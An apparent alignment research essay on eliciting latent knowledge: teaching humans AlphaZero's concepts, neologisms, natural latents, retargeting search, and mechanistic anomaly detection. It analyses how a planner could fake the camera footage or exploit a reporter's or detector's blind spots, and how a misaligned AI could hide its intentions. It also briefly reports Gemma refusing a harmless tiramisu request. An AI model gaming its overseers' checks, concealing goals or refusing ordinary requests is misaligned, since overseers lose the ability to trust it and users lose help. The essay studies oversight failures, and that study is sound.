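The grandmasters improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did equally well on 3 and did worse on 2. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept because there were so few players. They acknowledge that the new puzzles may have been easier, and that the first round may simply have taught the players to look for strange moves. Testing the players on concepts they hadn't studied would have helped rule this out.

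In one puzzle, a grandmaster moves a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moves it two squares further, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose. The pawn's advance weakens the protection around Black's king, so in one continuation White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. That sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the first four puzzles and two of the next four.

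Provoking a weakness is an old idea in chess, and much of what AlphaZero taught the players was how to combine familiar ideas in ways that break the usual rules. So these concepts were probably not very far from human ones. Even so, Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear exactly what the puzzles for this concept have in common, so the player seems to have learned something that nobody could state.

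That might be enough for the vault's owner, who could label new cases after learning to recognise a kind of tampering from examples. But a grandmaster can see the whole chessboard and play through AlphaZero's continuation to see why it works. In the vault, footage of perfect tampering would look just like footage of a safe diamond, so the owner would have to learn to recognise the tampering from the actions or from the predictor's internal state.

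### Explaining a concept in words

Describing a concept may be harder than teaching it by example. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) asked language models to explain why Stockfish, the strongest chess program, rates one move above another. The explanations had to use "motifs", which are yes-or-no properties of a position written as short programs. They gave each model four positions that followed the better move and four that followed a worse one.

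Press and Golubev then tested the motifs on 24 new positions. In eight, play had begun with the better move but a later mistake had lost the advantage. A motif that captured the real reason for the advantage should be absent from those eight. Each motif's score was its lowest accuracy on any of the three groups of positions.

Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, scored 3.1% on average when asked directly for motifs. One of its motifs merely recorded which squares the two queens were on. Its score rose to 29.6% when it first built a library of motifs more common in winning positions than in losing ones, and then chose from it. Fifteen titled chess players preferred explanations from the library method about 60% of the time, but the margin of error included no preference.

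These scores measure whether a motif applies to new positions, not whether Stockfish uses anything like it. Some motifs were also very contrived. One rule from GPT-5.5 had a branch for positions with both queens, no bishops, at least two knights on one's own side and advanced pawns near the enemy king. A person can understand this rule without gaining a useful concept.

We can test whether someone has understood a concept by asking them to apply it. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests having a model teach a person one of its concepts, then checking how well the person predicts the concept's value on new examples. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends a stricter test, based on the computer scientist Donald Michie's idea of "ultra-strong" machine learning, in which the system must teach people to do better than they could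 by studying the data themselves. The AlphaZero study didn't include this comparison, so we don't know how much the grandmasters would have improved by working on the puzzles without AlphaZero's continuations.

*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) did include it. The participants practised on electrical circuits and then applied what they had learned in two related areas. Some studied alone, some read explanations from a system based on a language model, and some read explanations by an expert. The paper concludes that the generated explanations were not yet good enough to teach the strategy of choosing the most informative examples. People already had this concept, so the difficulty was in the teaching.

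### New words for a model's concepts

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people will need new words for machine concepts. Chess players can discuss positions quickly because they have words like "fork" and "pin". A new word also discourages researchers from assuming that a model's concept of "sentiment" is the same as ours. Hewitt and colleagues accept that people can name a concept without understanding it, and say that a useful new word must refer to something its users could learn with help.

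Hewitt and colleagues add a new word to a language model's vocabulary and train only the vector that represents it. In one experiment, Gemma, a small model from Google, wrote several replies to each request and rated them. The researchers then trained a new word to mean whatever distinguished the replies Gemma rated highest from those it rated lowest. Gemma's ratings averaged 3.8 out of 5 for replies that were supposed to be "extremely" the new word and 3.2 for replies that were supposed to be "extremely not" the new word. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" the new word, Gemma refused, which fits the low ratings it often gave its own refusals.

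A model can also try to explain a new word. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained a word to produce one-sentence answers and asked Gemma for synonyms, one of which was "lack". This seemed wrong, but when they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same word reduced the median answer from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words "machine-only synonyms".

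Researchers checked each explanation by putting it in the prompt in place of the new word. Across seven simple concepts, the new words produced 92% of the intended change in behaviour on average. Longer explanations produced 83%, and the best one-word synonyms produced 39%.

This test shows that an explanation works on the model, but not that a person would understand it. If a reporter told the vault's owner that the room had "a lack diamond", the owner would probably think the diamond was gone, whatever the model meant. To test that, researchers would have to ask people to use the explanation to predict what the model will do.

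In most of these experiments, people chose the concept in advance, such as flattery or short answers. The concept closest to an alien one was "more probable according to a stronger Gemini model", which people can define but can't recognise by reading. The model gave such answers 67% of the time when prompted with the new word, compared with 28% when the prompt contained examples instead. People can therefore use a word to communicate a distinction to a model even when they can't see the distinction themselves.

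Some later work focuses on communicating human concepts to models. *Concept Tokens* (2026) trains new words on written definitions, and *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) uses new words to control a model's behaviour. Neither task requires finding a concept that people lack.

### Extending human knowledge with AI

If the predictor has thousands of unfamiliar concepts, learning them one at a time may be too slow. Christiano and colleagues consider using AI to extend human knowledge more broadly in order to get better training data. People who understood more kinds of tampering could correctly label cases that a simulator of less well-informed people would get wrong.

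The first strategy uses no AI assistance. One trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool an observer, and then labels what happened. Suppose people could think of 100 flaws in the camera's software. The operator exploits flaw 9, but the observer thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90, and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer will get the label wrong. But training could produce a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer who checks all 100 flaws. That reporter would match the operator's labels but still miss tampering that relies on physics nobody knows.

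The next strategy is for AI assistants to help people learn that physics by proposing hypotheses, designing experiments and explaining the results. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest, although training them to be honest is itself a hard problem.

Even then, the assistants might take too much compute to train. The predictor learned through gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in whatever way improves its predictions. People doing science make only changes that someone understands. Christiano and colleagues see no reason why both processes should lead to the same knowledge with the same amount of compute. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein shapes, might take much less compute to train than a system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does.

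This matters because Christiano and colleagues want a method that needs only slightly more resources than training the AI without it. Within that limit, the assistants might teach people only part of what the predictor has learned. A reporter that simulated these better-informed people would match all their labels but still miss any tampering that relied on what they hadn't been taught.

Imitative generalisation tries to avoid this cost by searching directly for the best change to the human Bayes net. A model learns to predict what forecasts people would make, with AI assistance, if they adopted a proposed change z. The search then looks for the change that leads to the best forecasts. One way to score a change is:

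score(z) = sum of log P(what the camera shows | forecasts by people who have adopted z)

People would use the improved net to operate the vault and label the results. Because the search optimises prediction directly, it might find knowledge as efficiently as gradient descent does.

The net that predicts best might not contain the concepts the owner cares about. Suppose one change adds facts about transistors and keeps the nodes for "diamond" and "robber", and people who adopt it always give the true footage a probability of 90%. Another change replaces the whole net with unfamiliar variables and raises this to 92%. A search for the best predictor would select the second net. Its users can forecast the footage very well, but they can't label it by whether the diamond is there. Requiring the net to keep a node called "diamond" wouldn't be enough, because the node's meaning could change.

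The natural abstraction hypothesis makes this second counterexample less likely for diamonds, because if diamonds are a natural concept, a good predictive net should contain something close to it. The hypothesis helps less with the first counterexample, because people might share the predictor's concept of a diamond but still lack the resources to learn everything it has modeled about transistors.

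### Can people learn whatever an AI learns?

Wentworth is more optimistic, claiming that people can pick up basically any natural abstraction in their environment once they pay attention to it. This could be true even if Christiano and colleagues are right about the effort required. If each concept takes a week to learn, a person could learn any one of them, but learning a million would take about 19,000 years. Wentworth's claim also doesn't cover variables that aren't natural abstractions, such as a weighted sum of thousands of weak cues.

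Evidence from Go supports Wentworth. In 2016 AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that surprised expert commentators. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites research by Shin and colleagues showing that human players have since improved by breaking with traditional strategies. AlphaFold is less encouraging. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) notes that its success hasn't given people new intuitions about how proteins fold, and classes AlphaFold as a discovery that people can't learn.

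But AlphaFold may not have any compact concept for people to learn, because its predictions might depend on too many small interactions to summarize. Wentworth could then say there was no natural abstraction to learn. If every failure can be explained this way, though, his claim can't be tested. To test it, researchers would need to decide which concepts count as natural before finding out whether people can learn them, for example by measuring how well each one satisfies mediation and redundancy.

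A fair experiment would start with a random sample of variables that interventions show a model uses. Schut and colleagues taught only concepts that had passed a test of teachability, so their results can't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. Researchers would then teach the sampled concepts to one group of people, let another group study the same data alone, and test both on new examples. If people repeatedly failed to learn concepts that had scored as natural, despite plenty of time and good teaching, this would count against Wentworth's view.

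To test the argument about the time and computation that teaching requires, researchers could repeat the experiment with increasingly capable models and record both. Christiano and colleagues would have more reason to worry if these grew faster than the time and computation needed to train the models. The AlphaZero study offers one hopeful sign. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, the earlier version of AlphaZero played positions involving a concept as well as it would have after 10,000 to 250,000 further steps of ordinary training. Learning a concept from a teacher therefore took much less training than discovering it. However, the teacher and the student had the same design, and a person's brain is very different from both.

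Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines surpass people, because we don't yet know how to do what those machines will be able to do. But machines can surpass people without necessarily having new concepts. A chess program, for example, can beat a grandmaster by calculating further with the same concepts. Schut and colleagues distinguish faster calculation from knowledge and new ways of reasoning, and try to teach only the last two.

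### Reporting only the consequences

The vault's owner may not need to learn the predictor's unfamiliar concepts. Christiano and colleagues suggest translating alien sociology into predictions about individuals. Similarly, a reporter could translate only what an unfamiliar concept implies for the diamond.

Let w be a variable in the predictor that no person has a concept for. An honest reporter can take w into account without describing it:

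P(diamond is safe) = sum of P(diamond is safe | w) × P(w) over all values of w

The answer includes the effect of w on the diamond, but leaves out everything else about w. Suppose plan A leaves w at 0, plan B sets it to 1, and the diamond has a 99% chance of being safe tonight under both plans. If someone later restarts the cameras, the chance of theft is 1% when w is 0 and 60% when w is 1. An owner who asks only about tonight gets the same honest answer for both plans. The owner could ask what would happen after a restart, but might have no reason to without knowing about w.

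The vault's search makes such omissions more dangerous. It looks through many plans for ones that yield good answers to the owner's questions, so it may choose a plan with bad effects that those questions don't cover. The owner could ask a broader question, such as whether the predictor knows anything that would change their mind about the plan. To answer, the reporter would need an accurate model of what the owner cares about, and would have to use it to choose which facts to mention rather than to say whatever the owner would find reassuring.

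A report of consequences also leaves out the reasoning behind them, so the owner can't spot the mistake if the predictor is wrong about how w affects the diamond. Reporting consequences removes the need to translate w, but the owner still has to translate "the diamond is safe" correctly, which requires training a reporter that uses the predictor's beliefs about the diamond.

Pierucci and colleagues distinguish identifying a variable from understanding it, which suggests a further safeguard. The reporter could warn the owner whenever a plan gives an influential variable a value it almost never has under ordinary plans. Some warnings would be false alarms, since a new plan can be unusual but harmless. But in the example, if w is nearly always 0, the owner could choose plan A without learning what w means.

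## How do translation plans fail when only some concepts are shared?

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy, but it still requires Alice and Bob to make identical predictions about the observables. A person and an AI will never predict anything complicated in exactly the same way. This matters because nearly identical predictions don't always lead to nearly identical natural latents.

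### Tiny mixtures

Wentworth (2024), in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, gives a counterexample about a communication channel. X₁ is the message sent, a million random bits, and X₂ is the million bits received. If the channel works, X₂ is an exact copy of X₁, and the message is a natural latent because it explains the whole connection between X₁ and X₂ and can be recovered from either one. If the channel is broken, X₂ is noise unrelated to X₁, so there is no connection to explain and the natural latent is a constant with no information.

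Alice is almost certain that the channel works, and Bob is almost certain that it is broken. Each gives the other possibility a chance of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion:

Alice's model = (1 − 2⁻⁵⁰) × working + 2⁻⁵⁰ × broken

Bob's model = 2⁻⁵⁰ × working + (1 − 2⁻⁵⁰) × broken

The usual measure of how far apart two models are is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(Alice ‖ Bob) = average of log₂ [P(x | Alice's model) / P(x | Bob's model)], over outcomes x that Alice's model generates

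Alice's model nearly always generates matching messages, and it gives each of these about 2⁵⁰ times the probability that Bob's model does, so the divergence is about 50 bits. It is also about 50 bits in the other direction, because Bob's model gives mismatched messages higher probability by the same factor. Fifty bits is as much evidence as 50 heads in a row give that a coin has two heads rather than being fair, but it seems small next to the two million bits that the observables contain.

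Both latents are almost perfectly natural, even though Alice's contains a million bits and Bob's contains none. Alice's latent is the message. Its only error is a redundancy error of about a billionth of a bit, which comes from the 2⁻⁵⁰ chance that the output reveals none of the million bits. Bob's latent is the constant, which leaves about a billionth of a bit of the connection unexplained.

Other message sizes show that no bound proportional to the divergence is possible. The middle row of the table is the example above.

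| Bits in the message | Chance given to the other possibility | Divergence | Error in each latent | Difference between the latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2⁻²⁰ | 20 bits | 10⁻³ bits | 1,000 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 2⁻⁵⁰ | 50 bits | 10⁻⁹ bits | 1,000,000 bits |
| 2⁵⁰ | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 100 bits | 10⁻¹⁵ bits | 10¹⁵ bits |

If the divergence doubles from 50 to 100 bits, the gap between the latents can grow about a billionfold while both latents become even more natural.

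Alice and Bob are close only in this technical sense. They expect different outputs from the channel nearly every time, and Wentworth accepts that the two models are intuitively very different. So the example doesn't show that agents who agree about almost everything they see can have unrelated concepts.

It does resemble the vault, though, if X₁ is what is in the room and X₂ is the footage. For an owner who trusts the camera, the latent "what is in the room" connects the two. A predictor that has worked out that the plan will disconnect the camera has no such latent, because the footage won't depend on the room. If the owner gives tampering a 1% chance and the predictor gives it 98%, about 12 bits of evidence separate them. Small updates can therefore change which latents are natural in exactly the cases the owner needs to ask about.

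### Repairs to the theorem

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* has included a partial repair since July 2024. Each agent builds its latent by resampling. It draws a new X₁ from its distribution given X₂, and a new X₂ from its distribution given X₁. Alice's draws nearly always reproduce the message and Bob's are nearly always noise, so the latents still differ by about a million bits of information. Alice and Bob still disagree about which values the latent is likely to take, but they now agree, to within about 100 bits, on what any given value implies about the observables.

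That would be good enough for a reporter, which is meant to tell its owner things the owner doesn't expect. Wentworth proves a general version of this result but calls the bound mediocre because it grows with the number of variables. One could apply the result to a few variables at a time.

Another repair replaces probabilities with the lengths of computer programs. A latent is then natural if it helps give the shortest description of some actual data, whatever each agent expected beforehand. If two messages are identical, Alice and Bob can both shorten their descriptions by storing the message once. A difference of 50 bits between their starting assumptions adds only about 50 bits to the errors. But no program can always find the shortest description of data. Both agents also need the same data, which the vault's owner doesn't have.

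There is also a positive result that a latent is approximately natural under each possibility in a mixture if it stays natural however the possibilities are weighted. The diamond's location doesn't meet this condition if one possibility is a screen over the camera, because the footage then no longer reveals the location.

Some commenters doubt that the original result is a problem. One commenter imagines a new paper with an experiment that decides between two theories of how to predict brain activity. Researchers might start dividing up the brain differently after reading only the abstract, so a few bits of information can reasonably change a whole set of concepts. Another suggests that realistic agents would keep a separate set of concepts for each possibility and assign each set a probability. Alice and Bob would then share both sets and disagree only about the probabilities. This seems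 right for a broken channel, which everyone can imagine, but the owner of the vault can't keep a set of concepts in reserve for a kind of tampering that nobody has thought of.

### If natural abstraction fails

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth works out what would follow if AI systems had fundamentally alien concepts. The argument starts from the expectation that someone will build AI agents that are far better than people at pursuing goals. People would have almost no bargaining power against such agents, so human safety would depend on the agents' goals.

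Suppose nobody can translate human concepts faithfully into an agent's ontology, perhaps because the translation is too long to fit in the system. Developers then can't give the agent human values. They also can't make it follow instructions reliably, because it can't represent what the words mean. An agent that wanted to keep humans around would care about its own version of "human", and might replace us with something that fits that version but takes fewer resources. Researchers using interpretability would find rough correlations that break down in new situations. Corrigibility would help only if the concept were natural enough to carry over into a very alien ontology.

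The agent would also know that its goals would diverge from ours, so it would have a reason to hide its intentions. People would die once some agent changed the world enough to make the translation fail. Wentworth considers a 99% probability of doom reasonable in such a world and gives a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about alien ontologies.

One commenter objects that such an AI would also be much less dangerous. In the commenter's view, an AI that can't understand what we want can't understand our physics textbooks either, so it would have to rediscover science through slow experiments, and it would be bad at manipulating people. This is a fair point against the extreme case, but it doesn't apply to an AI that shares our concepts of electrons and lacks our concept of wellbeing, which is roughly what Yudkowsky expects. Such an AI could use the textbooks and still have no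 good translation of the things people most want to protect.

Wentworth also calls the extreme case an oversimplification. It is more realistic to expect that a translation exists but is long in the AI's internal language, so developers would need very high precision to instil it. As a rough calculation, suppose a translation works only if every bit is right, and training gets each bit wrong independently with probability e. A translation of L bits then works with probability (1 − e)ᴸ. For a 95% chance of success, e can be at most about 1 in 600 for a 30-bit translation and about 1 in 20 million for a million-bit one. Real translations may tolerate some mistakes, but a long one still has more places where training can go wrong.

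Yudkowsky suspects that the main disagreement is over whether machine learning can reliably aim an AI at what a translation picks out. He doubts that it can, even if a reasonably short translation exists. Wentworth doesn't expect ordinary training to do this either, and hopes to set the AI's goal directly.

### Reporting and retargeting

*The Plan* outlines this approach. Researchers would first learn enough about abstraction and agency to read an AI's concepts reliably. They would then look through those concepts for a good goal and "retarget the search", which means replacing the current goal of the AI's planning process with the chosen concept and leaving the process itself unchanged. This assumes that the AI has a general planning process with a goal that researchers can locate and replace.

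A reporter and a retargeted search both need shared concepts, but they fail differently as fewer concepts are shared. The table follows Yudkowsky's ordering, in which overlap is greatest for the natural world and smallest for values.

| Concepts that the model shares with people | What a reporter can answer | What a retargeted search can aim at |
|---|---|---|
| Objects, people's behaviour and values | Whether the outcome is good | Good outcomes |
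| Objects and people's behaviour | Who took the diamond, and whether anyone was hurt | Preventing theft and injury |
| Objects only | Where the diamond is | Keeping the diamond in place |
| None | Nothing reliable | Nothing that people would recognise |

When a concept is missing, a reporter can't answer the questions that depend on it. The owner can still use its other answers and, if the reporter indicates that it can't answer, can reject the plan or investigate. But a retargeted search keeps acting on whatever goal it has. Suppose it has 100 units of effort to divide between guarding the diamond and keeping the building fit for people to work in, and every extra unit of guarding makes the diamond slightly safer. If its goal mentions only the diamond, it will put all 100 units into guarding and make the building unusable, even if nothing in its goal is hostile to the staff.

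A commenter on *The Plan* thinks this problem affects the most important goals. Concepts like "love", "humour" and perhaps "consciousness" may be less natural for AIs than for people. Even a good translation of our present values might not be enough, because how they change as we learn and reflect also depends on how our minds work. The commenter thinks developers would have to aim instead at coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought further. An AI is unlikely to form that concept unless someone teaches it, and even then the commenter doesn't see how to point a search at it.

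The two plans differ less if a search uses the reporter's answers to choose actions, as in the SmartVault. Anything the owner doesn't ask about then has as little protection as it would under a retargeted search.

### Fifty concepts

Many judgments depend on a large number of concepts. To decide whether a plan leaves a town better off, one might need "income", "illness", "consent", "friendship" and dozens more. Suppose that a judgment relies on 50 concepts, and that each translates correctly with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that all of them do is:

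0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08

To raise this to 95%, each concept would have to translate correctly about 99.9% of the time. Translations that look good individually can therefore give a poor result when a judgment needs all of them.

Independence is a strong assumption. If the errors always occurred together, all 50 translations would be right 95% of the time. If the errors were spread out as much as possible, at least one translation could be wrong every time, because 50 error rates of 5% add up to more than 100%.

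A common cause seems more likely than either extreme. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the model's ontology is close to ours, in which case each concept translates correctly with probability 0.99, and a 10% chance that it is alien, in which case the figure is 0.59. The average for each concept is still 0.95:

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.59 = 0.95

But the chance that all 50 are right is now much higher:

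0.9 × 0.99⁵⁰ + 0.1 × 0.59⁵⁰ ≈ 0.54

Nearly all of this probability comes from the case where the model's ontology is close to ours. In the alien case, the chance of 50 correct translations is less than one in a hundred billion. Developers would therefore benefit a lot from knowing which case they were in. They could perhaps find out by testing a sample of concepts whose translations they can check, but the sample would mislead them if it contained only physical concepts and the mismatch was in values.

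A judgment may also be correct despite a few mistranslations. For example, mistranslating "friendship" might matter little to a plan for repairing a bridge. If the translations are independent and up to five can be wrong without changing the judgment, the chance of a correct judgment is about 96%. This tolerance depends on the mistakes being accidental, but a planner's mistakes may not be accidental.

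### A planner that finds the mistakes

Suppose the translation wrongly approves one plan in every 1,000. If the owner picks a plan at random, the risk is 0.1%. Now suppose that a planner considers many plans and carries out the one with the highest score, and that a plan scores higher if it exploits a mistake than if it really protects the diamond. This could easily happen if real protection is expensive and faking it is cheap. The planner then chooses a bad plan whenever it comes across one:

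P(at least one bad plan among N) = 1 − 0.999ᴺ

For 1,000 plans this is about 63%, and for 10,000 it is more than 99.99%. The translation is still correct for 99.9% of plans. A planner that searches for high scores may need far fewer attempts than one that samples at random.

The result would be different if bad plans only tied with good ones. If a million plans all get the top score, 1,000 of them are bad, and the planner picks one at random, the risk of picking a bad one stays at 0.1%. Developers could therefore reduce the danger by limiting how hard the planner searches, or by accepting any good enough plan instead of the highest-scoring one, though either change would make the planner somewhat less useful.

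They could also ask several questions about the same fact. The owner might ask whether the diamond is in the vault, whether anyone has carried a diamond out, and whether the stone on the pedestal is the original. If each answer has an independent 5% chance of being wrong in the planner's favour, all three are wrong about once in 8,000 plans. A planner that tries 10,000 plans would still find about one such plan on average. If all three answers depend on the same mistranslation of "diamond", the extra questions don't reduce the chance of error.

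Partial convergence is most dangerous when a planner optimises against the translation. A translation that is accurate on ordinary cases and vague on edge cases would be useful to someone who only wanted to understand the model, but when a planner optimises against it, the outcome depends on the edge cases.

### Asking only clear questions

One response is to rely on fewer concepts. Narrow elicitation, the version of ELK that Christiano and colleagues chose, requires correct answers only when the question is unambiguous. A question about theft might involve only "diamond", "vault" and "take". If each concept independently has a 95% chance of being translated correctly, all three are right about 86% of the time. If physical concepts translate correctly 99.9% of the time, the figure is 99.7%.

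Christiano and colleagues think that narrow questions might be enough to keep people safe. The owner may only need to ask whether people will stay alive, unharmed and free to go on thinking about what they want, leaving harder questions, such as whether a plan leads to a good future, to those people. This removes the need to translate "a good future" into the model's ontology, and so removes most of the objection about coherent extrapolated volition.

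Some of the remaining concepts are still difficult. "Alive" is mostly physical, but "free to go on thinking" excludes manipulation, and the boundary between manipulation and honest persuasion depends on how human minds work. An AI that shares only our physical concepts could report that everyone was alive but miss that someone had manipulated them into something they would never have agreed to with a clear head.

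If a planner scores well whenever the reporter doesn't answer "the diamond is gone", it may also look for plans that make it unclear whether the diamond is still there, such as replacing its atoms one at a time. The owner can prevent this by treating every unclear case as if the diamond were gone, but that works only if the reporter recognises unclear cases, and it would rule out some useful plans. Even for the clearest question, narrow elicitation still needs a training method that produces the direct translator.

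### Looking for unusual reasons

Another fallback avoids translation almost entirely. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, which checks whether a model is producing an output for its usual reasons. Developers would first collect cases they trust, such as ordinary days in the vault when the footage shows a diamond. They would then try to explain which parts of the predictor's computation lead it to predict a picture of a diamond in those cases. For a new plan, they would check whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction.

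Normally, the predictor forecasts a picture of a diamond because it computes that the diamond is there and that light from it will reach the camera. With a screen over the lens, it forecasts the same picture because of what the screen displays. Removing the part of the computation that deals with the real diamond would ruin the forecast in the normal case but leave it unchanged with the screen in place. The lack of effect is a warning sign that the forecast doesn't depend on the real diamond, and people can detect it without knowing that this part of the computation represents a diamond.

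This goes further than watching for unusual values of single variables, because every variable might have a familiar value while the prediction depends on them in an unfamiliar way. The method could therefore still work if the model's ontology shared nothing with ours, whereas a reporter and a retargeted search would both fail.

The detector has other weaknesses. A warning doesn't tell the owner what is wrong. Installing a new lamp changes how light reaches the camera, so a strict detector would flag this harmless change. A lenient one might miss a screen that replays yesterday's footage, because the picture still comes from the real diamond by a longer route. If the trusted cases include undetected tampering, the detector will treat tampering as normal. And if a predictor combines thousands of weak cues, the reason for each forecast might differ slightly, which would make "the usual reason"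 hard to define.

The planner can also search for the detector's mistakes. Suppose that 10,000 of a million plans involve tampering, and that the detector catches 99.9% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless plans. About 940,000 harmless plans survive, along with ten that involve tampering. A planner that chooses at random from these will almost certainly pick a harmless one, but if the ten tampering plans score highest, a planner that picks the top-scoring plan will choose one of them.

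The method also needs a precise definition of an explanation. "The network's weights produced this output" explains every case equally well, so it would never flag a case as anomalous, while a list of every activation would make every case look new. The Alignment Research Center has been trying to find a mathematical definition between these extremes. In 2024 it described the two main uses for such explanations as detecting anomalies and estimating the probability of very rare behaviour. By late 2025 it was concentrating on the more basic goal of estimating a network's average output from its structure more accurately than by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation.

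Developers could combine the two fallbacks by trusting a narrow reporter only when the detector finds nothing unusual. The reporter would then mostly handle cases like those in its training data, where the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers. However, the owner would have to discard or investigate every flagged plan, including many of the unfamiliar but harmless ones that make a capable AI worth using.
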